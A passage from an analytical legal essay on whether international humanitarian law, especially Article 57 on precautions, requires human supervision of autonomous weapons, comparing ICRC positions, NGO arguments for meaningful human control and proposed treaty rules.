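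The ICRC also considers whether an attacker can rely instead on a technical feature, such as a sensor-based fuse or a self-deactivation mechanism. In its view, such a feature does not in itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. This seems right. A timer that destroys the munition after an hour is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't justify the commander's doing without a link if one was also practicable and would have saved the passengers.

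More controversially, the ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues. This contradicts the view of lawyers such as Schmitt and Thurnher that a reasonable decision at launch can satisfy the law. Taken literally, the ICRC's claim would also make artillery hard to justify, since a gun crew can do nothing more for civilians once the shell has left the barrel. The claim is easier to defend when read with the sentences before it, where the ICRC says that attackers must gather information up to the launch and, "to the extent feasible", during the attack. On that reading, advance instructions are insufficient when the attacker could feasibly have done more later.

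### What changed between 2019 and 2025

In 2019 the ICRC asked governments what follows if autonomy makes precautions unfeasible. By 2025 it had answered that the attacker must consider what precautions other weapons would have allowed, and it applied this to warnings as well as to cancelling attacks.

The position paper uses weaker language about supervision than the earlier statement. The statement said that weapons "must remain" under supervision, while the paper, in its reading of existing law, says that the rules "may require" a weapon that permits intervention. The paper also does not repeat the test under which using a weapon that nobody can call off "would likely be unlawful".

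The ICRC's *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, dated March 2024, came between the two. It says that IHL requires control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon itself at every stage. The ICRC made the same point at the GGE's final session in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. One can reconcile this with the 2019 statement by treating supervision as one way of controlling effects. But a government that wants to use unsupervised weapons would much rather cite the 2024 submission than the 2019 statement.

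The ICRC also became clearer about when an attack begins. In 2019 it described the weapon as initiating attacks itself, some time after activation, and wanted people to make the legal assessments "reasonably proximate in time" to those attacks. In the position paper the attack begins at activation, so the duty to cancel covers the whole half hour of searching. The ICRC still worries about outdated assessments, but it now addresses this by asking users to anticipate every reasonably foreseeable change and by recommending limits on the area and duration of use.

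This creates a difficulty for supervision that the 2019 statement did not have. The 2019 test ruled out using a munition that nobody could call off if there was a reasonable likelihood that the bus would appear, which suggests that one with an operator might have been acceptable. Under the position paper, the same likelihood seems to make activation unlawful even with an operator, because the user must ensure at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful. So if the commander could foresee the bus, the munition should not have been activated, and if the commander could not, it is unclear how Article 57 could require a precaution against it.

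Foreseeability is probably a matter of degree. A commander who has checked the road and found it unused has no reason to expect a bus, but knows that vehicles sometimes appear unexpectedly. That risk can be too small to make the attack indiscriminate and still large enough to justify an easy precaution. The ICRC accepts that "residual challenges" remain even with a predictable weapon that targets only objects, and it proposes supervision partly to deal with them.

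### Availability, military cost and supervisors who make things worse

The choice-of-means argument compares weapons that the attacker could have used, and it is not always obvious which those are. A unit may have only munitions without links while a brigade 30 kilometres away has plenty with links. If the enemy's troop carriers are going to stay parked for a week, the commander can probably send for the other munitions. If they are about to attack, waiting is not practicable. The argument by itself also does not cover a government that has never bought a munition with a link, although that government may have caused the problem as much as the commander at the truck did.

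The alternative may also put the attacker at a military disadvantage. A weapon under human control may be slower or have a shorter range, and its operators may have to come closer to the enemy. The ICRC includes military considerations in its definition of feasibility, but does not say how much disadvantage an attacker has to accept.

The ICRC differs here from Schmitt and Thurnher, who would require the human-controlled weapon only if it neither reduces the chance of success nor puts its operator at significant risk. For example, a supervised munition might destroy its target 85 per cent of the time and an unsupervised one 90 per cent, while supervision halves the expected harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher's test would not require the supervised munition, because its chance of success is lower. On the ICRC's approach, the commander has to weigh the five-point drop against the reduction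 in civilian harm, and might have to accept the lower chance of success. The treaty definition fits the ICRC's approach better because it puts humanitarian and military considerations into the same assessment and makes neither decisive by itself, though it doesn't determine the result.

In some attacks, requiring human supervision would increase civilian harm. Suppose the alternative to a small unsupervised munition is a crewed aircraft with a heavy bomb. The crew can abort until they release the bomb, but if they go ahead, it also destroys the houses next door. Choosing the aircraft so that a human can intervene would then defeat the purpose of the rule. Supervision can also do harm when the weapon stays the same. If an automatic gun is protecting a town from incoming missiles, a supervisor who wrongly stops it from firing may let one through.

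The ICRC's wording doesn't require the worse option in such cases. Its argument covers alternatives that "make it possible to minimize civilian harm", and the heavy bomb is not one of them. The word "possible" could mislead, though, because nearly any supervisor makes it possible to prevent some harm. A commander needs to know whether supervisors in those conditions usually do prevent it, and how often they stop strikes that would have protected people. Answering those questions requires evidence about human performance, which the ICRC's legal argument can't provide.

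### What the ICRC proposes for a treaty

The ICRC acknowledges that it is both interpreting existing law and asking for new law. In its 2024 submission, it says that existing rules "do not hold all the answers" and that states disagree about what those rules require of autonomous weapons. It has called for new binding rules since 2021.

The ICRC's proposed rule on supervision would require states to ensure, "to the maximum extent feasible", that a human user can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it where appropriate. A weapon that does not allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC defines a self-destruction mechanism as a built-in mechanism that automatically destroys the weapon. In its 2024 text, it also calls for a back-up by which the weapon deactivates itself, for instance when a battery it needs to operate runs out permanently.

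| | Conditional duty under Article 57 | Rule proposed by the ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | When supervision is practicable and would reduce civilian harm in the attack | To every autonomous weapon that the treaty does not ban, as far as supervision is feasible |
| Whom it concerns | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | Developers as well as users |
| If supervision is not feasible | The duty lapses | The weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself |
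| Legal force | Depends on how one interprets existing law | None until states adopt it |

Because the proposal covers development, it would apply to a government that never bought a munition with a link. The ICRC sometimes writes as though existing law already applied to such a government. In its position paper's discussion of Article 57, the ICRC says that autonomous weapons "need to be designed" so that the user can monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate the weapon. It says that a weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

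It is safer to read that passage as part of what the ICRC wants than as part of existing law. Although it looks like an account of what Article 57 requires, no part of Article 57 mentions design or self-destruction. The sentence about self-destruction repeats the 2024 treaty proposal almost word for word, and a footnote in the proposal cites the 1996 protocol on mines as the source of the language. That protocol imposed such requirements only after governments agreed on it, and only for mines and similar devices.

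Article 36 of the Protocol, the one existing rule about new weapons in general, obliges a state that is developing or acquiring a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already lead states to impose many of the limits it recommends. For a munition without a link, however, reviewers may conclude that troops can lawfully use it over empty desert and should not use it near roads. That would restrict its use, but the government could still buy it.

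The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes little on supervision. The GGE was about to finish elements for a possible agreement, and the ICRC urged governments to keep the draft's practical measures on human judgement and control in full detail. It recommended two new provisions, one banning autonomous weapons that target people and one restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It did not propose adding its own clause on supervision "to the maximum extent feasible".

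The restriction on targets would reduce the need for supervision in some attacks. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. If autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, nobody has to notice when a bus stops being a lawful target. The restriction would not protect the passengers in the other bus case, where the munition was already looking for such an object, a troop carrier, and might mistake the bus for one. A sensor or an operator able to tell them apart would help.

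The draft's measures also required less than the ICRC had proposed in 2019, when it asked for awareness of the target area as well as a means of intervening. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed among the draft's measures "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, and recommended keeping it. An operator might have that ability without any view of the road. When the ICRC defended the measures at the final session, it insisted that they were a mandatory minimum. It also pointed out that the word "can" already qualified some of them, so users had to be able to do these things but did not always have to do them.

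An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said states should ensure that these weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. That wording would let a developer fit a timer and leave out the link even where one would be easy to provide. The ICRC's proposal accepts self-destruction as a substitute only where supervision is not feasible, which keeps some pressure on developers to provide the link. For now, neither text has legal force. A review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

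### What the munition does when the link fails

A commander who chooses the munition with a link also has to choose its link-loss default, because the link may fail during the flight.

The ICRC's proposed fallback does not settle what that default should be. Its 2024 wording requires the weapon to stop functioning as an autonomous weapon when it no longer serves the military purpose for which its user launched it. A munition that lost its link after five minutes, kept looking for troop carriers for another twenty-five, and then destroyed itself in a field would seem to meet that requirement. There is an older precedent for a stricter rule. The ICRC notes that some of the rules states agreed on in 1907 for submarine contact mines required the mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them. A similar rule for munitions would require them to hold fire after losing their link.

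An invented example shows how much depends on the default. Over many launches, an army's munitions are about to carry out 100 strikes, of which 96 would be lawful. In the other 4, something has changed since activation, such as the arrival of a bus, and anyone who knew would have to call the strike off. The example assumes that each launch looked lawful at activation, since on the ICRC's view a commander who expected unlawful strikes could not lawfully have activated the weapon. The link works 80 per cent of the time. When it does, the supervisor stops 70 per cent of the unlawful strikes and mistakenly stops 5 per cent of the lawful ones.

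Of the 4 unlawful strikes, the supervisor sees 3.2 on average and stops 2.24. If the munition strikes when the link is down, the remaining 1.76 go ahead. If it holds fire, the 0.8 that the supervisor can't see don't happen either, leaving 0.96. Of the 96 lawful strikes, the supervisor sees 76.8 and wrongly stops 3.84, so 92.16 go ahead if the munition strikes on link loss and 72.96 if it holds fire. The last two rows repeat the calculation for a link that works only 20 per cent of the time.

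| Arrangement | Unlawful strikes | Lawful strikes | Unlawful share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 4 | 96 | 4.0% |
| Link up 80% of the time, strikes on link loss | 1.76 | 92.16 | 1.9% |
| Link up 80% of the time, holds fire on link loss | 0.96 | 72.96 | 1.3% |
| Link up 20% of the time, strikes on link loss | 3.44 | 95.04 | 3.5% |
| Link up 20% of the time, holds fire on link loss | 0.24 | 18.24 | 1.3% |

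With the good link, the supervisor accounts for most of the reduction in unlawful strikes. Adding a supervisor to a munition that strikes on link loss prevents 2.24 unlawful strikes and 3.84 lawful ones, or about 1.7 lawful strikes for each unlawful one. Changing the default to hold fire prevents another 0.8 unlawful strikes and 19.2 lawful ones, or 24 for each. The ratios differ because the supervisor can tell lawful from unlawful strikes fairly well, while the default stops them in the proportion in which they occur, 96 to 4.

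With the poor link, the outcome depends almost entirely on the default. If the default is to fire, 3.44 of the 4 unlawful strikes still go ahead, even though the army could truthfully say that its munitions have supervisors. If the default is to hold fire, that number falls to 0.24, but the army also loses about four fifths of its lawful strikes. A commander who knows the link will be poor is in effect choosing between an almost unsupervised weapon and one that seldom fires, and may do better with a different weapon.

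These results also depend on the supervisor's skill. If the supervisor stopped only 20 per cent of the unlawful strikes that came into view, 3.36 of the 4 would go ahead with the good link and the strike default. Changing the default would then prevent more unlawful strikes than the supervisor does.

IHL sets no acceptable rate of unlawful strikes and no number of lawful strikes that an attacker must give up to prevent an unlawful one. The ICRC pointed out that even the measures it defended at the GGE in 2026 contained no precise limit on the area or duration of a weapon's use. Counting strikes would not be enough either, since one unlawful strike might kill forty people on a bus while one lawful strike destroys an empty truck.

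The attacker still has to justify the default. Someone chooses it before launch, knowing that links fail, so it is as much a part of the choice of means and methods under Article 57(2)(a)(ii) as the choice of munition. The default can also determine whether anyone complies with the duty to cancel. Suppose the operator recognises the bus and sends the command to stop, but the link drops before the command arrives. It is now apparent that the strike would be unlawful, and only the default can prevent the strike.

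The military disadvantage of holding fire varies a great deal. If the munition can wait for the link to return and then attack the same troop carrier, the army may lose only ten minutes. But an enemy who learns that the munitions hold fire under jamming will jam them, which gives it an easy defence. Link failures also depend partly on location, whereas in the example they are random. Buildings block signals, so failures may be more common in towns, where civilians are. Jammers, however, are likely to be near the forces they protect, where most targets are lawful.

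The commander may therefore want different defaults for different parts of the flight. If the munition can find its position without the link, it could be set to strike on link loss inside a valley that soldiers have just searched, and to hold fire within a kilometre of any road. This would prevent many of the unlawful strikes while giving up few lawful ones, so where such a setting is available, it is hard to see how a commander could call it unfeasible.

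## NGO arguments and the claim that every attack needs human judgement

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want people to control every use of force, which they think takes more than a working link and a sensible default for when the link is lost. They regard the ability to stop a weapon as only part of that control. Their main coalition is Stop Killer Robots, whose founders include Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Article 36 is a British group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons. ICRAC is a group of academics and other experts, and is easy to confuse with the ICRC.

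### What campaigners mean by meaningful human control

All of these organisations ask for "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, credit Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate from 2013 onwards. Article 36, in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), calls it a placeholder, and says that "sufficient" or "necessary" control would also do. The group wants control over individual attacks, though not absolute control, since nobody who fires a weapon knows exactly what will happen. It names four elements:

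- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the weapon, the aim and the surroundings
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability.

The NGO Article 36 would have weapons reviewers assess the potential for intervention by asking how long the weapon operates, how many times it can strike, what it reports back, and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its settings after activation. A munition that transmits only its position and battery level would do badly, even with a stop button. The elements of the assessment also affect each other, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need to search a smaller area for less time.

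The group's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomed deactivation mechanisms as one way to limit an attack but cautioned against seeing them as "a solution in themselves". The group also wanted limits on the types of target a weapon can engage, partly because civilian vehicles may resemble the military ones a user intends to attack. The bus example involves the same problem, and a narrower target profile would leave the operator with fewer mistakes to catch.

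Human Rights Watch (2025) is more concerned with timing. It told governments that the control a kill switch provides depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Limits set before launch also become less useful the further ahead they are set. Human Rights Watch concluded that people should exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before", because the user has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in rapidly changing surroundings.

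ICRAC's then chair, Sharkey (2018), was more critical of supervision. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* lists five conditions for meaningful control, including the ability to notice changes since the attack was planned, enough time to deliberate, and a means of aborting quickly. But Sharkey calls it "unacceptable" for a program to select the target while a human has only a limited time to veto the strike. Under time pressure, people tend to suppress doubt and accept what the machine proposes. A veto also lets the strike go ahead unless someone objects, which Sharkey thinks undermines the presumptions in IHL that protect civilians, such as the presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

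If Sharkey is right, the conditional duty may sometimes require an arrangement that a leading campaigner rejects. But Sharkey compares a hurried veto with a person who studies the target and then decides to attack. Under the conditional duty, the alternative is having nobody there at all, and a hurried operator might still save the bus. The philosopher Peter Asaro later left more room for supervision. Speaking for ICRAC in its *Statements* (2025), he said that weapons aimed at objects such as military vehicles could be allowed to target autonomously if rules ensured that humans "can safely supervise those systems".

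Human Rights Watch reports in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that the United States and Israel have proposed the phrase "appropriate human judgment". The organisation thinks "judgment" and "control" have much the same aim, but that "control" is more likely to guarantee the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. Stop Killer Robots (2021) also prefers "control", because it covers both judgement and actions. A commander who judges an attack carefully and then launches a munition that has no communications link has exercised judgement, but has no further control over the munition.

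Campaigners also want human control so that someone can be held accountable for unlawful deaths. A weapon cannot be punished, and Human Rights Watch argues that a commander who could not have prevented a strike would usually escape liability for it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) goes further and says that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. An operator who had only two seconds to press a stop button could easily be blamed for a strike, but that blame would be hard to justify. The NGO Article 36 similarly says that fair accountability depends on users being meaningfully responsible for the effects of their weapons.

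### Which of these claims are about existing law

These arguments support three different legal claims, and campaigners often make more than one of them in the same document.

**Existing law requires supervision where it is feasible.** Campaigners seldom state this conditional duty explicitly. Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of ICRAC, come closest. They find it "questionable" whether removing human judgement and supervision is compatible with the duty to take all feasible precautions. They reason that unexpected changes on the battlefield disrupt AI systems, and that systems built with machine learning can make bizarre mistakes that a human operator would easily detect. Brehm's *Targeting people* (2019), a note for Article 36, invokes the duty to do everything feasible to verify that targets are not protected. That duty does not by itself require supervision, because an attacker can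 also verify targets before launch.

Human Rights Watch implies that existing law requires human judgement in every attack. It says that complying with the proportionality test means making the assessment at the time of the specific attack. It has also relied on the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons operating without meaningful human control would violate both. Lawyers disagree about how much legal effect the clause has by itself. The clause also fits awkwardly with an argument from Article 57, because it applies to cases that the Protocol doesn't cover, while deriving a duty to supervise from Article 57 assumes that the Protocol covers this case.

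All of these organisations want a new treaty that requires human control, and they put most of their effort into this. The NGO Article 36 says the existing legal framework is insufficient. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing IHL, and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but did not make clear that a weapon without it would be banned. Human Rights Watch was willing to accept that wording in place of "meaningful human control" as long as the draft included the ban.

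It would be a mistake to cite the campaigners' treaty proposals as interpretations of Article 57. The proposals also do not prove that existing law lacks the rule they call for, because Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted a treaty that would both clarify and strengthen IHL, and governments sometimes write down what they already consider binding. The campaigners' best precedent is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch reasonably takes this to mean that human control mattered to the governments that wrote it. But those governments drew the line by agreeing on a treaty, not by interpreting existing law, and the treaty does not apply to anti-tank mines.

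### The human-judgement requirement

The best argument that IHL already requires human judgement does not depend on the Martens Clause. It starts from the way the ordinary rules work:

1. IHL places its duties on people. States and armed groups are abstract entities that can act only through human beings, and Article 57(2)(a) is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. Some of these duties require an evaluation in context. Whether a bridge is a military objective depends on what the enemy is using it for, and whether civilian deaths would be excessive depends on what the attack is expected to achieve.
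3. A person who has a duty to evaluate something does not fulfil it by letting a machine produce an answer, because the machine has no legal duties and cannot answer for the result.
4. A person must therefore make the evaluation for every attack, and if nobody can, the attack must not take place.

The ICRC accepts most of this. It says that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement", and that people remain accountable for determinations that "cannot be delegated to machine processes". In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the purpose. It also notes that in 2019 the GGE affirmed that human judgement is essential to ensure the use of these weapons complies with international law. The GGE's statement is less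 specific than the ICRC's position because it leaves open who must judge what, and when.

ICRAC offers the most ambitious defence of the third step. In a statement for ICRAC, Asaro argues that proportionality is a moral judgement about the value of a military objective, a community's infrastructure and human lives. These values are not numbers, he says, so representing them as numbers in a program is arbitrary. He concludes that killing someone on the basis of an algorithm's output is also arbitrary. Human Rights Watch adds that the judgement draws on experience and on a capacity for empathy, which can hold people back from killing.

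The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is more doubtful. A rule can assign a duty to someone without specifying how they must carry it out. An officer who has to verify a target can use a thermal camera without transferring the duty to it. The officer could next use software that identifies the target, and then software that also fires. Jensen holds that the law permits this last arrangement if the weapon performs well enough. The ICRC would ask whether a person had assessed the attack and had good grounds for relying on the software. This test is stricter, but it does not rule out the arrangement either.

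At the GGE, the United States rejected any general standard of human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States called the wording a new term and not a requirement under IHL, and pointed out that states interpret such terms differently. This objection works better against the phrase "human control" than against the four steps above, which do not use it.

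### Whether judgement before activation is enough

The main reply, similar to Schmitt and Thurnher's argument, is that a commander can meet the requirement for human judgement before activating the munition, because it then carries out a decision a person has already made.

A commander can judge in advance that an autonomous weapon may attack tanks in an empty stretch of desert, because a tank will almost certainly still be a military objective half an hour later. The commander generally cannot make that judgement in advance about any building the enemy may be using. A target profile can describe the building, but whether it is a lawful target depends on facts that may not exist yet when the commander writes the profile.

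The ICRC says that the judgement can be made only before activation, because an autonomous weapon by definition needs no human intervention afterwards. The judgement has to cover every possible strike, so the user can make it only under strict limits on targets, area and time. The ICRC's requirement for human judgement therefore does not by itself require anyone to watch the munition. The ICRC bases its case for supervision on precautions instead.

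Campaigners give two reasons why judgement before activation may not be enough. The first is that it separates the duty to protect civilians from the ability to fulfil it. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a Dutch proposal under which commanders would exercise control when planning an attack. They accept that this may work for targets whose existence and position are known in advance. But they argue that, for a loitering weapon that looks for targets of opportunity, the proposal "drives a wedge" between the state's duty of care towards civilians and its ability to influence what happens after activation.

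Campaigners' other reason for insisting on control over individual attacks is that the word "attack" can be stretched. The NGO Article 36 worries that autonomy will encourage armed forces to apply it to larger operations. If an afternoon of strikes across a district counts as one attack, a single human judgement that morning meets the requirement, even if nobody gave much thought to any particular strike. The ICRC instead guards against this danger by treating each target the weapon engages as a separate attack, even though all of these attacks begin at activation.

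The reply succeeds when the commander can foresee what the weapon will meet. A commander who can't has not made the judgement that the law requires, and must narrow the attack, use another weapon or not launch. This does not mean that an operator must watch the weapon. A sound judgement made before activation would come too early only under the stricter version of the argument, which Human Rights Watch seems to favour.

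### How the two claims differ

| | Conditional duty to supervise | Human-judgement requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the text | Mainly the duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm, in Article 57(2)(a)(ii), supported by constant care and the duty to cancel | The fact that the rules address people and require evaluation, especially in Article 57(2)(a); for some, the Martens Clause |
| Conditional or absolute | Applies only where supervision is practicable and would reduce civilian harm | Applies to every attack |
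| Before or after activation | The attacker arranges supervision before activation and carries it out afterwards | Before activation for the ICRC; at the time of the specific attack for Human Rights Watch |
| Facts that would defeat it | Heavy jamming, an engagement too fast for intervention, or supervisors who do not help | None about feasibility or performance; only a different reading of the law |
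| If machines come to err less than people | Survives as long as a supervisor still prevents enough harm | Unchanged |

The conditional duty may still require supervision of a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose a munition strikes the wrong vehicle 2 times in 100, while pilots attacking similar targets do so 5 times in 100. If an operator watching the munition would catch one of its two mistakes, supervision would halve the number of wrong strikes, and the duty would still apply where supervision is practicable. Supervision helps if the operator notices things the machine misses, which is possible even for someone who makes more mistakes than the machine overall.

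An attacker can meet either requirement while failing the other. Suppose a commander spends a morning studying a valley's roads and traffic patterns, then limits the attack to tanks within a small area for ten minutes. This satisfies the ICRC's version of the human-judgement requirement, because a person has assessed every strike that could reasonably occur. But the commander uses a munition that nobody can recall, although an equally good one with a link to an operator is available. If an operator would have reduced the remaining risk to civilians, this breaches the conditional duty. If there was no munition with a link and no other practicable way to reduce the risk, the same attack breaches neither requirement.

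Supervision adds to the assessment that Article 57 requires before an attack but cannot replace it. Suppose a unit launches a munition over a town that nobody has examined, expecting an operator to watch the video and stop any bad strikes. Even if the link works and the operator is alert, nobody has judged whether the attack is lawful. The operator may recognise a bus, but can't tell whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive without knowing what the attack is meant to achieve. An operator who lets twenty strikes go ahead has also not necessarily assessed each one, because the munition can strike without the operator's decision.

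### Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme

Amoroso and Tamburrini think most attempts to define meaningful human control fail because they rely on one formula for every weapon. A rule strict enough for a munition searching a town is too strict for a gun that shoots down rockets.

They begin instead with what human control is for. It should act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. They then propose "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part describes what the weapon is meant to do, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from Sharkey.

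| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if there is time to deliberate | Default |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Exception for targets planned in advance, or places where civilians are absent |
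| L4 | A program selects and strikes, and a person can stop it | Unacceptable | Exception for defence, for example against rockets |
| L5 | A program selects and strikes with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Never allowed |

The two versions of L4 differ slightly. Sharkey describes a person with restricted time to veto a strike, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a supervisor who can override the weapon and abort. Their examples of acceptable L4 weapons include Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which protect sites from incoming shells and rockets. States would have to agree internationally on each exception. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, are reasons to use L1 or L2.

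The munition in the bus case loiters, searches for targets of opportunity and operates near a road. Under this scheme it would need L1 or L2, so a person would have to choose the troop carrier before the munition could attack it, and the munition would no longer be an autonomous weapon. The conditional duty is much more permissive. It would allow L4 for this munition, and L5 if supervision was not practicable and the attack complied with the other rules.

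The scheme has a practical advantage over a duty based on feasibility, because a commander can look up the required level before the battle and an outsider can check it afterwards. It also avoids banning defensive weapons that protect towns. But Amoroso and Tamburrini present it as the content of a future protocol, and it would be difficult to read five levels and a list of exceptions into Article 57. The exceptions also reintroduce some of the considerations that make feasibility uncertain. For example, someone must confirm that no civilians are present before L3 is allowed for an attack on targets of opportunity, and that confirmation may go out of date.

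### Whether a perfectly lawful weapon would still be objectionable

Most arguments for supervision assume that the weapon will sometimes make mistakes. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than humans do, and still objects to the weapons.

Their argument is about the freedom not to shoot. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature, not a Fascist.

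Shany and Shereshevsky draw two conclusions from cases like this. The first is about dignity. As long as a person makes the decision, both the attacker and the target can believe that things might turn out differently, and this belief is part of what makes a life one's own. The second is about IHL, which permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. Human forces use this permission selectively. A force of autonomous weapons might attack every lawful target, all the time, which could make the war far more destructive even though each strike would be legal.

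This gives the supervisor a different job from the one under the conditional duty. Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, so a supervised weapon can meet their standard, but a judgement made only at launch does not. Under the conditional duty, an operator who stops a lawful strike has normally made a serious mistake, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky see some of those interruptions as the reason for having an operator. The conditional duty also protects civilians, and the man with the trousers was a combatant.

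They add that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering, although the argument makes that conclusion harder to justify. It would also be weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes showed mercy, although that mercy would follow a program.

There are good objections to the argument. People at war are also capable of cruelty and panic, so they may use their freedom to depart from a plan to do something worse. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this problem for arguments based on compassion, and try to avoid it by valuing choice itself. They then have to explain why a choice is worth preserving if it makes the results worse on average. Artillery is another difficulty, because a gun crew 20 kilometres away cannot see the people it fires at, and few people think that this alone makes shelling incompatible with human dignity. One could answer that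 somebody chose to shell that place at that moment, but this answer also makes the decision to launch an autonomous munition seem more important.

Shany and Shereshevsky find it "challenging" to identify any rule of IHL that explicitly requires meaningful human control, and they doubt that existing law prohibits weapons without it. They suggest basing such a requirement on the Martens Clause or the principle of humanity. They find more support for it in human rights law, which they think might take priority on humanitarian concerns that nobody foresaw when states codified IHL. They also warn that states may ignore obligations derived from general principles. The ICRC took a similar approach in 2009, when it said that attackers should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and key states and commentators largely rejected its position.

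### Why some campaigners want more than feasibility

Many campaigners argue that a duty to supervise only where practicable offers the least protection where the danger is greatest. Jamming, speed and long distances are common in war, and all make supervision harder. The attacker also makes the first judgement about what is practicable. Human Rights Watch argues that the level of human control should determine whether the circumstances are suitable for using a weapon, rather than circumstances determining how much control is needed. It cites cluster munitions, which defenders often said would be safe against tanks in a desert, but which states repeatedly used in cities and towns once they had them.

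A duty to supervise autonomous weapons where feasible may also lead to supervision in name only. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) argues that automation bias and time pressure undermine accountable decisions even where human oversight is "nominally present", and calls meaningful human control a "non-negotiable standard".

The deepest disagreement is about the purpose of control. Article 57 deals with civilian harm in armed conflict. It does not cover the dignity of enemy soldiers, or police forces that might use similar weapons. Roos Boer of the Dutch peace organisation PAX said in a statement for Stop Killer Robots that human control has purposes beyond compliance with existing law, and regretted that the GGE's draft tied control more closely to compliance. PAX published the statement in *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next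 step, protecting humanity* (2026) repeats the concern that focusing on compliance could downplay the broader importance of control. ICRAC adds that managing risks is not enough to morally justify killing. This directly challenges the conditional duty, which consists largely of managing risks.

Defenders of the conditional duty have a good answer to the complaint about nominal supervisors. Providing an operator who has no time to act, or who approves everything, does not fulfil the duty because it does not reduce civilian harm. They can also answer part of the complaint about feasibility. On the ICRC's view, an attacker cannot claim that supervision was impracticable if another available weapon would have made it practicable. When the duty lapses, the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks still apply.

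Those who defend supervision as a feasible precaution have less to say about cluster munitions. Rules that depend on circumstances are easier to abuse than bans, and outsiders will rarely know enough about a particular launch to show that supervision was practicable. The best response is that a strict rule could also do harm, because guns that defend towns against rockets might fire too late if a person had to approve every strike. Campaigners partly accept this, since the NGOs Article 36 and Human Rights Watch both say that control need not be absolute, and Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for such guns.

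Defenders of the conditional duty can concede the point about dignity. A duty to take precautions for civilians does not explain why a machine should not kill a soldier, so a rule about that would need another legal basis or a new treaty. The conditional duty has the advantage of resting on the obligation to take feasible precautions, which governments already accept, rather than on human control, which the United States can call a new term.

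Some campaigners may still hesitate to rely on the Article 57 duty to supervise, because governments could decide that a duty that lapses when communications are jammed makes further law unnecessary. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that only new, specific law can stigmatise a weapon, and it is hard to see how a rule that permits the weapon whenever supervision is impracticable could do that.

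## What fielded weapons show about time, links and intervention

A duty to supervise autonomous weapons only where practicable has little effect if supervision is rarely practicable. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how often supervision is practicable.

The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons in use are supervised in real time. Its 2019 report cites a SIPRI survey that found 154 existing systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Another 50 recognised targets but left the decision to attack to a person. Mines are the exception to real-time supervision, since nobody watches a mine and decides whether it should go off. Armed forces have used them much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with what the ICRC calls unacceptable humanitarian consequences.

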